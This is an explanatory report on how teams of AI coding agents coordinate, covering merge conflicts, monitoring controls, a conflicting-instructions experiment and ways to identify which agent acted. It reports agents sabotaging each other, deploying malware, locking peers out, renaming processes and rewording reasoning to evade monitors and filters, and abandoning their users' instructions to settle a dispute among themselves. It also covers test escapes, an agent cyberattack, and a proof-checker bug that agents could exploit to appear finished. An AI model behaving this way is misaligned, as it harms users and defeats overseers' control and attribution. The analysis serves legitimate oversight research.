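The size of the benefit is less certain. In two CAID runs on one library, the agents passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests, mainly because the manager assigned a crucial file in only one run. Averages over a whole benchmark vary less, but chance could account for some of the three-point gap between shared and separate workspaces on Commit0-Lite. On that benchmark, CAID took more than twice as long as a single agent and cost about four times as much. CAID still merged changes one at a time, after testing, and performance fell when the number of engineers rose from four to eight.

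Geng and Neubig's agents had a common manager, but agents on GitHub often don't. The July 2026 study that counted these agents' overlapping pull requests also measured how often the requests conflict. It took one pair of simultaneously open requests from each of 747 repositories and repeated the merge with Git. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The second figure is based on at most 122 pairs, because only 122 repositories had overlapping requests from different products. Those repositories may also be busier or have more contributors, so the mix of products may not be the cause of the higher conflict rate.

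Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, so most conflicts were not in lists of the outside packages a project needs. Nearly 42% of conflicts were structural, meaning that one request deleted a file the other had changed, or both created a file with the same name. These figures exclude semantic conflicts because the researchers only checked whether Git could combine the text. The risk also grows with the number of open requests. If a request overlaps with five others and has an independent 19.8% chance of conflicting with each, it has a 67% chance of at least one conflict.

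### Swarms that build a game

Agents can reduce conflicts by not editing one another's files, and some newer models seem to do this without being told. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic varied the model and the prompt. One prompt told agents to form teams, another told them which kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive.

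Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. It scored each agent's code sharing by the proportion of its files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger proportion itself. An agent scores zero if its files contain only its own code, and close to one if it mostly makes small additions to other agents' files.

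| Models | Share of pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Very low in large swarms | Agents often changed the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

The two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, got worse as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by having one agent do almost all the work on each file. Cursor's agents had similarly avoided conflict by choosing small, safe changes. Only Sonnet 5 merged many requests while also doing substantial work on shared files.

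The prompts made little difference, which suggests that the models themselves account for much of the contrast. But a high merge rate did not produce a good game. With all three prompts, the games ran at a speed unsuited to human players, had confusing interfaces and were hard to learn. The merge rate measures whether agents can fit their changes together, which they can do even when the resulting game is poor.

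### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a project in which merging did lead to a working product. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The aim was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

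Each instance worked in a container with its own copy of the repository. No agent managed the others, and they had no chat or forum. They coordinated through Git:

1. An instance claimed a task by adding a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder of current tasks.
2. If another instance had already claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the newcomer to choose a different one.
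3. The instance did the work, fetched the others' changes and merged them with its own.
4. It sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim.
5. The software started a new instance in a fresh container, which chose the next task.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Dividing the work was easy at first, because the test suites had many separate failures and each agent could work on a different one.

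Once the agents reached the Linux kernel, sixteen of them made no more progress than one would have. The kernel was in effect one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Working in separate copies doesn't prevent this, because whichever agent resolves a merge conflict can discard the other side's work.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the program could narrow down the cause by switching some of the selected files back to GCC. Different instances then found different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took further testing.

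Towards the end, agents also commonly broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini responded by running the tests automatically and enforcing them more strictly, so that new commits could not break existing code. One agent's job was to combine duplicate code, because others kept rewriting functions that already existed.

The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model costs. It could build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still failed on some programs, produced slow code and relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is finished.

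### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, provides a stricter check than a test suite because a computer verifies every step. Twice in 2026, Anthropic had agents use Lean to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but the agents had to write it out in a form that Lean could check.

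In the first project, which Anthropic published in September, dozens of agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state. *Prove2Me* (2026), by Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work. The lab's software, also called Prove2Me, solved the problem. It kept a graph of which statements depended on which, so agents could look up what was ready to prove. It also put each statement and each proof in a separate file, which made conflicts less likely.

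For the second project, in November, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools. It gave 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 60 statements, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. It also gave them the definitions they needed, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Nobody steered them, though the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

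Each agent had a *sandbox*, an isolated environment on its own small virtual machine with no internet access. Each agent worked on its own branch and submitted proofs to the main branch through merge requests, and a grader checked them. The agents shared a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, exchanged notes and recorded finished work. Martin says Anthropic chose a database partly because its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents.

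Anthropic monitored the agents at several points:

| Control | When it acted | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Throughout the run | Kept each agent off the internet and away from the other machines |
| Gateway | At each outside request | Carried requests to the model, the repository and the database |
| Classifier | Before each action | Checked every shell command and file edit |
| Offline monitor | Afterwards | Reviewed every action the team took |

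The *gateway* was a program outside the sandboxes and their only connection to everything else. The *classifier* was an automatic check that ran before a command or edit took effect. Checking each action in advance can prevent harm, but it is a poor way to find semantic conflicts, since the renaming and the new receipt each look harmless alone. A later review can cover several agents' actions together, but only after they have happened. This delay is easier to accept when the work is on a branch that the operator can discard.

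Anthropic had recent reasons for caution. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In the proof project, an agent that tried something similar would have had to get past the classifier, and even then it would have had no internet connection.

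The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project and producing a proof one-seventh as long. The agents also had a newer model and started with results from the earlier proof, so these savings can't be credited to the new set-up alone. The run does show that 1,000 agents can combine their work through ordinary branches and a shared database when a computer can check each result.

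A proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted because of a bug. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers then fixed it. The bug is not evidence of a fault in Anthropic's proofs, but agents that aim only to satisfy a checker could exploit one like it to appear finished. A checker also can't verify that a statement means what its author intended. In the September project, Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main public library.

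### Why a production database is different

Merging suited both projects because an agent could quickly check whether the combined work was correct without asking the others. The compiler's tests and Lean could both reject a bad change automatically, although the tests covered only examples, while Lean checks a proof that covers every case. Mistakes also stayed inside the project, since no customer depended on an unfinished compiler, and Git could restore an earlier version.

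Separate copies work less well for a *production database*, which holds the live records of a business. A private copy starts to go out of date immediately, because customers keep placing orders while the agent works. There may also be no correct way to merge the copies. Suppose an account contains $100. One agent approves an $80 withdrawal on its copy, and a second agent approves a $70 withdrawal on another. Each withdrawal is valid on its own copy, but together they overdraw the account by $50. No test can determine which one to cancel, and the bank may have paid out both before the merge.

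Many business decisions cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A program can check that a refund does not exceed the original payment, but not whether the customer returned the item. Restoring an earlier version also does not reverse a payment or unsend an email.

Agents can still use branches for part of the work. Suppose an agent is writing a migration that splits customers' names into two columns. It can write the script on a branch and test it on a copy of the data. Someone then has to run the script on the live database while other programs are reading and writing, so that step needs a lock, a version check or a repair method such as CoAgent.

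The Fermat project made the same division. Its agents wrote proofs on 1,000 branches but claimed tasks in one live database. If each agent had recorded its claims in a private copy, hundreds of them could have spent hours proving the same statement and discovered the duplication only when they merged.

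## Agents given conflicting instructions

The agents that wrote the compiler and the proofs shared a goal, so a test or a proof checker could determine which changes to keep. This method can't resolve a conflict between two agents whose principals want incompatible things.

Suppose Ana tells her instance to have the website log customers out after 15 minutes of inactivity, for security. Ben, who has been getting complaints from customers, tells his instance to set this session timeout to 60 minutes.

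This is a *conflict of instructions*, in which no final state satisfies everyone. Here, no outcome is acceptable to both Ana and Ben. In a race, at least one order of operations would have worked, as in the to-do list and build-folder examples.

Comparing instructions in pairs doesn't reveal every conflict. If three instances must each reserve 40% of a server's memory, any two can succeed, but there isn't enough memory for all three.

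The methods that prevent races still work here, but they only determine who wins:

| Method | What happens | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The second instance waits, then overwrites the first one's value | Whoever gets the lock last |
| Version check | The software rejects the slower instance's write, so it reads the file again and resubmits | The instance whose write the software rejected |
| CoAgent's ranks | The write of the later-ranked instance takes precedence | Whoever has the later rank |

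Each result is serializable. If both instances stop after writing, both report success, though one principal's setting lasted only minutes. If both keep checking and correcting the value, it can alternate between 15 and 60 indefinitely, with every write passing the version check.

Someone has to choose between the conflicting instructions. Ana and Ben have the same employer, so a manager can do it. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, considers the harder case in which no principal has authority over the others' agents. The resolution must then come from an agreement between the principals, an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they all recognise.

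### The backend experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on what agents do when their instructions conflict and nobody has chosen between them. The researchers ran three instances of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a Python *backend*, the part of an application that runs on a server. One instance had to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

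All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work and began to sabotage one another. They stopped other agents' programs, cut off their access to the shared machine and deployed self-replicating malware, while trying to protect their own work.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent ends the conflict by locking others out |
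| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part |
| Truce | All agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or by some other means |
| Not settled | The agents reach none of these outcomes |

With Mythos 5, the company's most capable model when it came out in June, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

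The truce rate does not measure how the agents behaved before they reached a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first ended the conflict by force with a lockout, then reversed it and agreed to a truce. A business whose backend went through this would still have to deal with the disruption. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may take forceful action sooner.

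### Mistaken hostility and disguised actions

An agent that finds its work overwritten has little evidence of why. An intruder, a faulty script or a colleague's agent could all leave the same files behind. In this experiment, agents overwrote each other's work because of their instructions, but they treated the overwriting as hostility.

This mistake can mislead the people who investigate afterwards. If the Go agent tells its user that somebody is attacking the server, the user will probably call the security team, when it would be more useful to talk to whoever ordered the Rust version. The mistake can also make drastic measures seem justified. Anthropic quotes reasoning in which a Mythos Preview instance considered revoking the other agents' access. It recognised that this might harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the live system unusable.

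The agents that reached a truce had come to see the others as following conflicting instructions. Anthropic suspects that this depends partly on how consistently a model considers what others are trying to do, and attributes the worst escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to consider others' goals.

Some agents also disguised their actions. An Opus 4.6 instance planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 instance planned to pass off a script that attacked other programs as a routine system monitor.

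The quoted plans seem intended to get past the other agents' defences, not to deceive a later investigator. But a log that relied on the names programs reported would list the Rust agent's program under the TypeScript agent, and an investigator could blame the wrong user. A false name is more misleading than a shared login, which at least shows an investigator that several instances might be responsible. Operators therefore need to attribute actions using identifiers that agents cannot choose or change.

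One Opus 4.8 instance later admitted that it had "behaved badly" with a disguised program and that its peers had acted with integrity. Such admissions help investigators, but operators can't count on getting them.

### Whether agents may settle the conflict

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, they also chose a winner, after proposing a contest to see which language performed best. In the example Anthropic describes, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the codebase to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions.

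In its reasoning, the Rust agent predicted that Rust would probably win and described the proposal as self-serving but principled. It also warned itself not to appear to be looking for a metric that favoured Rust.

The contest was defensible. Only one version could replace the backend, so two of the three instructions would fail however the conflict ended. The contest replaced sabotage with a measurable test that all the agents accepted, and performance is a sensible reason to prefer one language. Waiting for the users might also have prolonged the disruption by hours.

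Some evidence suggests that agents can settle disagreements well when they share an objective. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) studied teams of agents that had to divide goals among themselves. For all seven models tested, letting the models resolve clashes reduced the average time to finish by 0.28 to 2.76 steps, compared with a fixed rule based on the agents' numbering. The results varied between trials, and two of the models still did worse than a simple method that used no language model. More importantly, an agent that gave up a goal could still be helping its team, whereas the Go agent's concession did nothing for the person who wanted Go.

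*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the contest transferred the final say over the work from the users to the agents. The user who asked for Go might have wanted it because the company's programmers know it, which a speed test would not take into account. A lawyer can negotiate a settlement but normally needs the client's consent to accept it. Similarly, the Go agent was told to migrate the backend, and its instructions did not allow it to bargain that task away.

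*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, rejects negotiation in natural language on the grounds that nobody can audit the result. Operators must instead declare rules for resolving conflicts when they deploy the agents, and the software refers any case the rules don't cover to a human. The claim about auditing is too strong, since an operator can save every message and benchmark result from a contest. But without rules declared in advance, an auditor who knew what the agents had agreed to would still have no standard for judging whether it was allowed.

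Letting agents make concessions also gives other parties a reason to press for them. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns that people dealing with someone else's agent may use flattery, pressure or false urgency to get concessions that its principal never authorised. Another agent could use the same tactics.

Training agents to be more accommodating could be risky, because an agent that readily drops its user's instructions to avoid conflict might also drop them to join in something harmful. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a Cooperative AI Foundation researcher, discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to one another. Anderson argues that developers want agents to avoid needless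 conflict without colluding, and to keep to their assigned goals without taking extreme action.

On balance, the agents had good grounds to stop fighting but not to choose the language. They could have stood down, undone their own sabotage and reported the conflict, which would have left the decision open. They could also have run the same benchmarks and sent the results to the users. Instead, they settled the matter themselves by handing over the codebase, so no identifiable person chose Rust or can explain the choice.

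The same contest would have been legitimate if the users had agreed to it beforehand. Principals could also authorise one of the three methods that *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) applies to conflicts on a power grid: negotiation between agents, a structured mediator or a fixed procedure. Another option is to let each principal veto a proposed settlement before it takes effect. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on AI assistants, describes proposals for such vetoes but leaves conflicts among several principals to future work.

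### Preventing the conflict

A notice on the server might have prevented the conflict by naming the backend's owner and stating that a migration to Rust was under way. The Go agent would then have known why the changes were happening and whom to ask. The owner also needs real authority. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes the failure of the "chief executive" in Anthropic's game-building swarms to a role that existed only in a prompt and carried no power to cancel work.

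Operators could also require agents to stop and ask when they find signs of a conflict. Current models may not do this reliably without such a rule. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions. When two conflicting lines appeared in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of cases. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for warnings by keyword, so they may have missed some. The largest model had 122 billion parameters, so more capable ones might do better. But these models saw both instructions, while each agent in the backend experiment saw only its own and had to infer the others from their effects.

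Software can apply the rule without relying on the agent's judgement. If the session timeout changes from 15 to 60 and back to 15 within an hour, the software could block further changes and alert a person. That person must have authority over the setting, because if each instance asks only its own principal, Ana will confirm 15, Ben will confirm 60, and the instances will go back to overwriting each other's changes.

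Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. The agents had administrator rights on the backend's machine, which made the lockouts possible. Without those rights, they could still have overwritten one another's backends, because each needed permission to deploy its own. To prevent that, the operator would have had to allow only one agent at a time to deploy, or require approval for each migration. Separate branches would have let all three agents finish their versions, but someone would still have had to choose which to deploy.

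*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines group delegation, a permission that is valid only if several principals authorise it. Suppose the backend has three owners and any migration needs approval from two. Any two pairs of owners share at least one person, so two incompatible migrations can both be approved only if somebody approves both. More generally, if n of m owners must approve, two approving groups share at least 2n − m people. If any single owner can authorise a migration, two different owners can approve incompatible ones.

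### How far the experiment applies to ordinary use

The researchers created the conflict by writing incompatible tasks and giving the agents administrator rights on the same machine. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, though it gives no data. The results show what happens once a conflict exists, but not how often an operator should expect one.

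Every run used three copies of one Claude model. Agents that reason alike may agree more easily on a criterion such as performance, so the truce rate could be lower among models from different companies. The rate might be higher if the agents knew about one another from the start.

Conflicts may become more likely as more people direct agents in the same place. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (June 2026) describes a shift from one person working with one agent to groups of people and agents sharing a workspace. The article presents these groups as pursuing common goals, but team members can still give incompatible instructions, as Ana and Ben did.

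Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not identify the case. It may be an incident described in Anthropic's June system card, the safety report published with Mythos 5, which the company found while monitoring internal use of the model. Agents solving mathematics problems had accidentally started in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many stopped the others' processes and tried to protect their own, in some cases by giving new processes misleading names.

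Some of these agents also wrongly believed that safety filters were stopping their processes because of words in their reasoning, so they decided to disguise their vocabulary.

Similar behaviour can arise from an ordinary setup mistake, as it did in this incident, without anyone designing a conflict. Anthropic calls such cases very rare. The agents here competed for resources, but their instructions did not conflict, so separate folders and request limits would probably have let them all finish.

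## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

The names that agents give themselves are not reliable identification, since some agents in Anthropic's backend experiment planned to disguise theirs. Operators can instead issue each agent instance a credential, and platforms can record who made each change. Researchers have also proposed ways to trace agents that carry no identification.

### Four levels of attribution

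An investigator may want to identify the agent instance, its *configuration* (the model, instructions and tools it runs with), its operator or its principal. Stopping further damage requires identifying the instance, and correcting a bad instruction requires identifying the configuration. A customer who wants compensation mainly needs to know who the operator is.

Suppose Ana and Ben's company has five instances working on its customer database. Ana has two that write sales reports, and Ben has three that delete old data. All five connect with the same *access token*, a string of characters that the database accepts in place of a password. At 14:32 the table of delivery addresses disappears. The database log shows the time, the deletion command and the token's name, "agents-prod".

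The log proves only that the command came from someone who had the token. The token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who presents it. *Back to the Future*, by Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that such tokens do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If no outsider had a copy, one of the five instances deleted the table. Ben's three are more likely to have done it, but an instance writing reports could also have deleted it by mistake.

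Other records may help identify the instance. If the instances ran on separate machines and the database stored network addresses, the address may show which one made the deletion. If the company saved every tool call, someone can search the calls for the deletion, though this may fail if the command was inside a script that several instances ran. The database cannot be used to identify the principal, because it never received Ana's or Ben's name.

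Now suppose that each instance has its own credential and that the company keeps a register of them. The log names "cleanup-4".

| Level | Shared token | Credential for each instance |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One of five, or an outsider with a copy of the token | cleanup-4 |
| Configuration | Report-writing or clean-up | Clean-up, with the model and instructions listed in the register |
| Operator | The company, if nobody copied the token | The company |
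| Principal | Ana or Ben | Ben, who started cleanup-4 according to the register |

Without the register, nobody could trace the name "cleanup-4" to a person. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a digital identity company, calls for identity data that include the owning organisation, the software context and the chain of delegation back to a legal person. Even a complete register shows only that Ben started the instance, and he may never have asked it to delete anything.

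### Credentials for each instance

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how operators can issue such credentials with existing technology. The authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Applied to the example, the method works as follows:

1. When an instance starts, the company's credential service checks evidence about it, such as which machine and software it is running on.
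2. If the evidence is satisfactory, the service issues a credential that ties the instance's identifier to a cryptographic key and expires after a short time.
3. When the instance connects to the database, the software around the model proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The service renews the credential while the instance is working. Once the instance stops, the credential lapses.

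If a credential is bound to a private key, a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. Some short-lived credentials, however, are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them until they expire. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent access keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. They also require operators to keep credentials out of the model's reach, because text planted on a web page could cause the model to reveal them.

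SPIFFE, a widely used system for identifying programs, uses identifiers that look like web addresses, such as "spiffe://company.example/cleanup/4". Each identifier names a *workload*, which can consist of several identical copies of a program. If Ben's three instances all shared an identifier ending in "cleanup", someone reading the log could tell which configuration they had but not which of them acted. To trace an action to one instance, an operator therefore has to include something unique to each run in the identifier.

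The company issues these credentials itself, so anyone who controls its credential service can issue a false one. This risk may be acceptable for an internal inquiry, but a customer in a dispute with the company would have to trust the company's service. An agent that can run commands inside another instance's environment might also be able to use that instance's key.

Separate credentials achieve little if an agent can also log in as its user. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents running on a programmer's computer under the programmer's account can impersonate the programmer and use everything the programmer can reach. If cleanup-4 found Ben's database password on his laptop and used it, the log would list its actions under Ben's name.

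Delegation also makes it harder to trace who was responsible for an action. If an agent starts a sub-agent and lets it use the same credential, the log records both agents' actions under the parent agent's identity. If the sub-agent has its own credential, the log records the sub-agent's identity but not the parent's.

### Tokens that carry the chain of delegation

A token can also record who is acting on whose behalf. The OAuth protocol lets people give one program limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. Its Token Exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another at an *authorisation server*, and the new token can list the programs that have acted so far.

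Suppose Ben asks agent A to clear out old data, and A hands the address table to sub-agent B:

1. Ben logs in and authorises A.
2. A obtains a token for B from the authorisation server.
3. B presents this token to the server and receives a new one for the database.
4. B sends its command to the database with the new token.

| Part of the final token | Value |
|---|---|
| Person for whom the work is done | Ben |
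| Current actor | Sub-agent B |
| Previous actor, nested inside the current one | Agent A |

The database can now log all three names. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits such a list without defining how programs should build, preserve or check it. In an earlier version of the proposal, they note that previous actors are "informational only". A server could leave A out, and a program holding tokens from two unrelated jobs might be able to combine them into a chain describing a handover that never happened.

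Their proposal offers two levels of evidence. In a *declared* chain, the authorisation server attests to the list, so whoever controls the server can falsify it. In a *verified* chain, each agent also signs its own step, and every new token carries a short code calculated from that step and the previous code. Forging A's step would require A's private key, and altering an old step would produce a mismatch with the later codes. The recipient of a token can also sign an acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for that step, which would make its acceptance harder to deny later.

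A full chain shows every service that receives it who is working with whom, which is a privacy problem. Prasad and colleagues let operators disclose the whole chain, selected actors or only the current one. They suggest disclosing the whole chain for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, and only the current actor for a bank's payment pipeline. If the database received only sub-agent B's identity, an investigator would need the authorisation server's records to trace the action back to A and Ben. An identifier shared by all the tokens in a job makes that search possible, provided someone has kept the records.

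The chain also covers only one path. If A starts five sub-agents, each one's token shows A and itself but not the other four, so an auditor has to collect all five tokens to see the whole group. Agents that share a repository can also influence one another without exchanging tokens. Suppose A leaves a note in a shared file saying the address table is obsolete, and one of Ana's instances reads the note and deletes the table. The token would name Ana and her instance, but not A.

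### Authorship marks in Git

Every Git commit names an author, but whoever makes the commit can type any name. Programmers can add a cryptographic signature, which proves that the commit came from someone with a particular key. If an agent works on Ben's computer and signs with his key, the signature is valid and identifies Ben rather than the agent.

Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out in its *Agent Trace* (2026) that this does not reveal whether a person, an AI or both wrote the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for recording this information. A record can list the coding tool, the model, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and the range of lines. To trace a line's origin, a programmer uses "blame" to find the commit, looks up that commit's record and finds the range containing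 the line.

The coding tool issues this mark. The format does not require a signature, so anyone with write access to the stored records can change them. A record may include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text, to help find lines that have moved. Cursor's examples use murmur3, a fast hash that was not designed to resist forgery. The open-source tool agentdiff signs its own records for each commit. Readers can use the signature to check that nobody has altered the record since, but not that the record was true when the tool signed it.

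Agent Trace describes the configuration better than the instance or the principal. It has no standard field for the user's name, and a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. When one agent hands work to another, the record can list a different model for part of the text, but two instances of the same model can't be told apart unless the record links to their separate conversations. Those links help only if someone has kept the conversations and the investigator can read them.

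Merging can also break the connection. Programmers often combine or replay commits to tidy a project's history, which gives the commits new identifiers. A record that refers to the old identifier may then be hard to find. Cursor lets each tool decide how to handle this and where to store the records. The format was still at version 0.1.0, and Cursor was inviting comments on it.

### Field ownership in Kubernetes

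Kubernetes, the software in the trial-deployment example, can record who last set each part of an object. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the server stores the name of a *field manager* and the time for each setting. If a program uses the "apply" operation to change a setting that another manager owns, the server rejects the change unless the program forces it. A forced change transfers ownership to the new manager.

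Field ownership could have helped with the session timeout that Ana wanted at 15 minutes and Ben at 60. If the setting were in Kubernetes and the two instances used different manager names, the server would reject the later instance's attempt to change the value. The rejection would show that someone else relied on the setting. The later instance could still force the change or use an ordinary update, which field ownership never blocks.

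The server keeps the ownership record, but the program making the change supplies the manager's name. Kubernetes' standard command-line tool uses its own name, "kubectl", by default. Five agents using this default would all appear as "kubectl", and the server would not detect any conflict between them. A dishonest agent could also give another agent's name. Programs can even edit the ownership record, although the documentation strongly discourages it.

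Field ownership does not record a chain of delegation. If A sends B to change a setting, the record shows whatever name B supplied. It also keeps only current owners, so a forced change removes the previous owner. Kubernetes stores the record inside the object, so deleting the object also deletes the record. Someone investigating a deletion like that of the address table would need a separate log.

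### Standards work in 2026

Much of the technology for identifying individual instances exists, but organisations have not yet agreed how to apply it to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible NIST project. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April, including on auditing and *non-repudiation*, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session.

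By autumn, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was planning a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves and obtain permissions. It had not issued final guidance. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites further comments without a deadline. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

Fisher and Galluzzo, whose article gives a sense of where NIST is heading, want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. They think businesses can start with SPIFFE and OAuth, but consider consumer agents harder, because a shop or bank has little control over what its customers use and may be unable to tell an agent from a person. They also caution against asking people to approve every action. Users who get too many requests start clicking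 "allow" without reading, which makes their approval weak evidence of what they wanted.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several proposals, including those by Kasselman and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months at most. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications offer building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. A company can choose one format for its own agents. The lack of a shared format is a bigger problem when an agent sends work to another company's agent, because that company's systems may not understand or preserve the delegation chain.

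### Marker-based tracing

Credentials help only if the agent presents them. The victim of an unidentified agent may see only its actions, while the company hosting the model has records of the session but does not know what the agent did elsewhere. This happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity, but nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

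Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose *marker-based tracing* to link the two sets of records. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, works with the *vendor*, the company that hosts the model:

1. The authorised body puts a distinctive marker, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19", in text that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read the text, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
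3. The vendor searches the text that customers' sessions sent to its models during that window.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and either acts against the accounts itself or passes the results to the authorised body.

Exact codes work well if nobody tries to remove them. The researchers recovered every code they placed in a conversation or in a server's responses to a hacking agent. Some codes on web pages disappeared when software summarised the pages before passing them to the agent.

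An operator who wants to avoid detection can have a program rewrite everything the agent reads. To counter this, the researchers use markers based on style or meaning, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. They secretly choose five properties from a longer list and work them into the text. Their conversation tests used a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. The vendor checks for the properties with a trained classifier and reports a match if it finds enough of them.

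| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

For the targeted rewriting, the researchers assumed an operator who knew the full list of properties and altered every one that appeared. This rewriting defeated most traces in conversations, but in a separate test with nine properties, it roughly doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

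False matches are a serious limitation. If 10,000 conversations were active during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches in a search for one responsible session. A second trace with new markers would leave about two, if its errors were independent of the first trace's, and would still find the right session 93% of the time. But errors may well recur, because some conversations naturally contain many of the listed properties. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a list of candidates for review. The detection rates may also be somewhat too high for web pages and hacking challenges, where the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more material to analyze.

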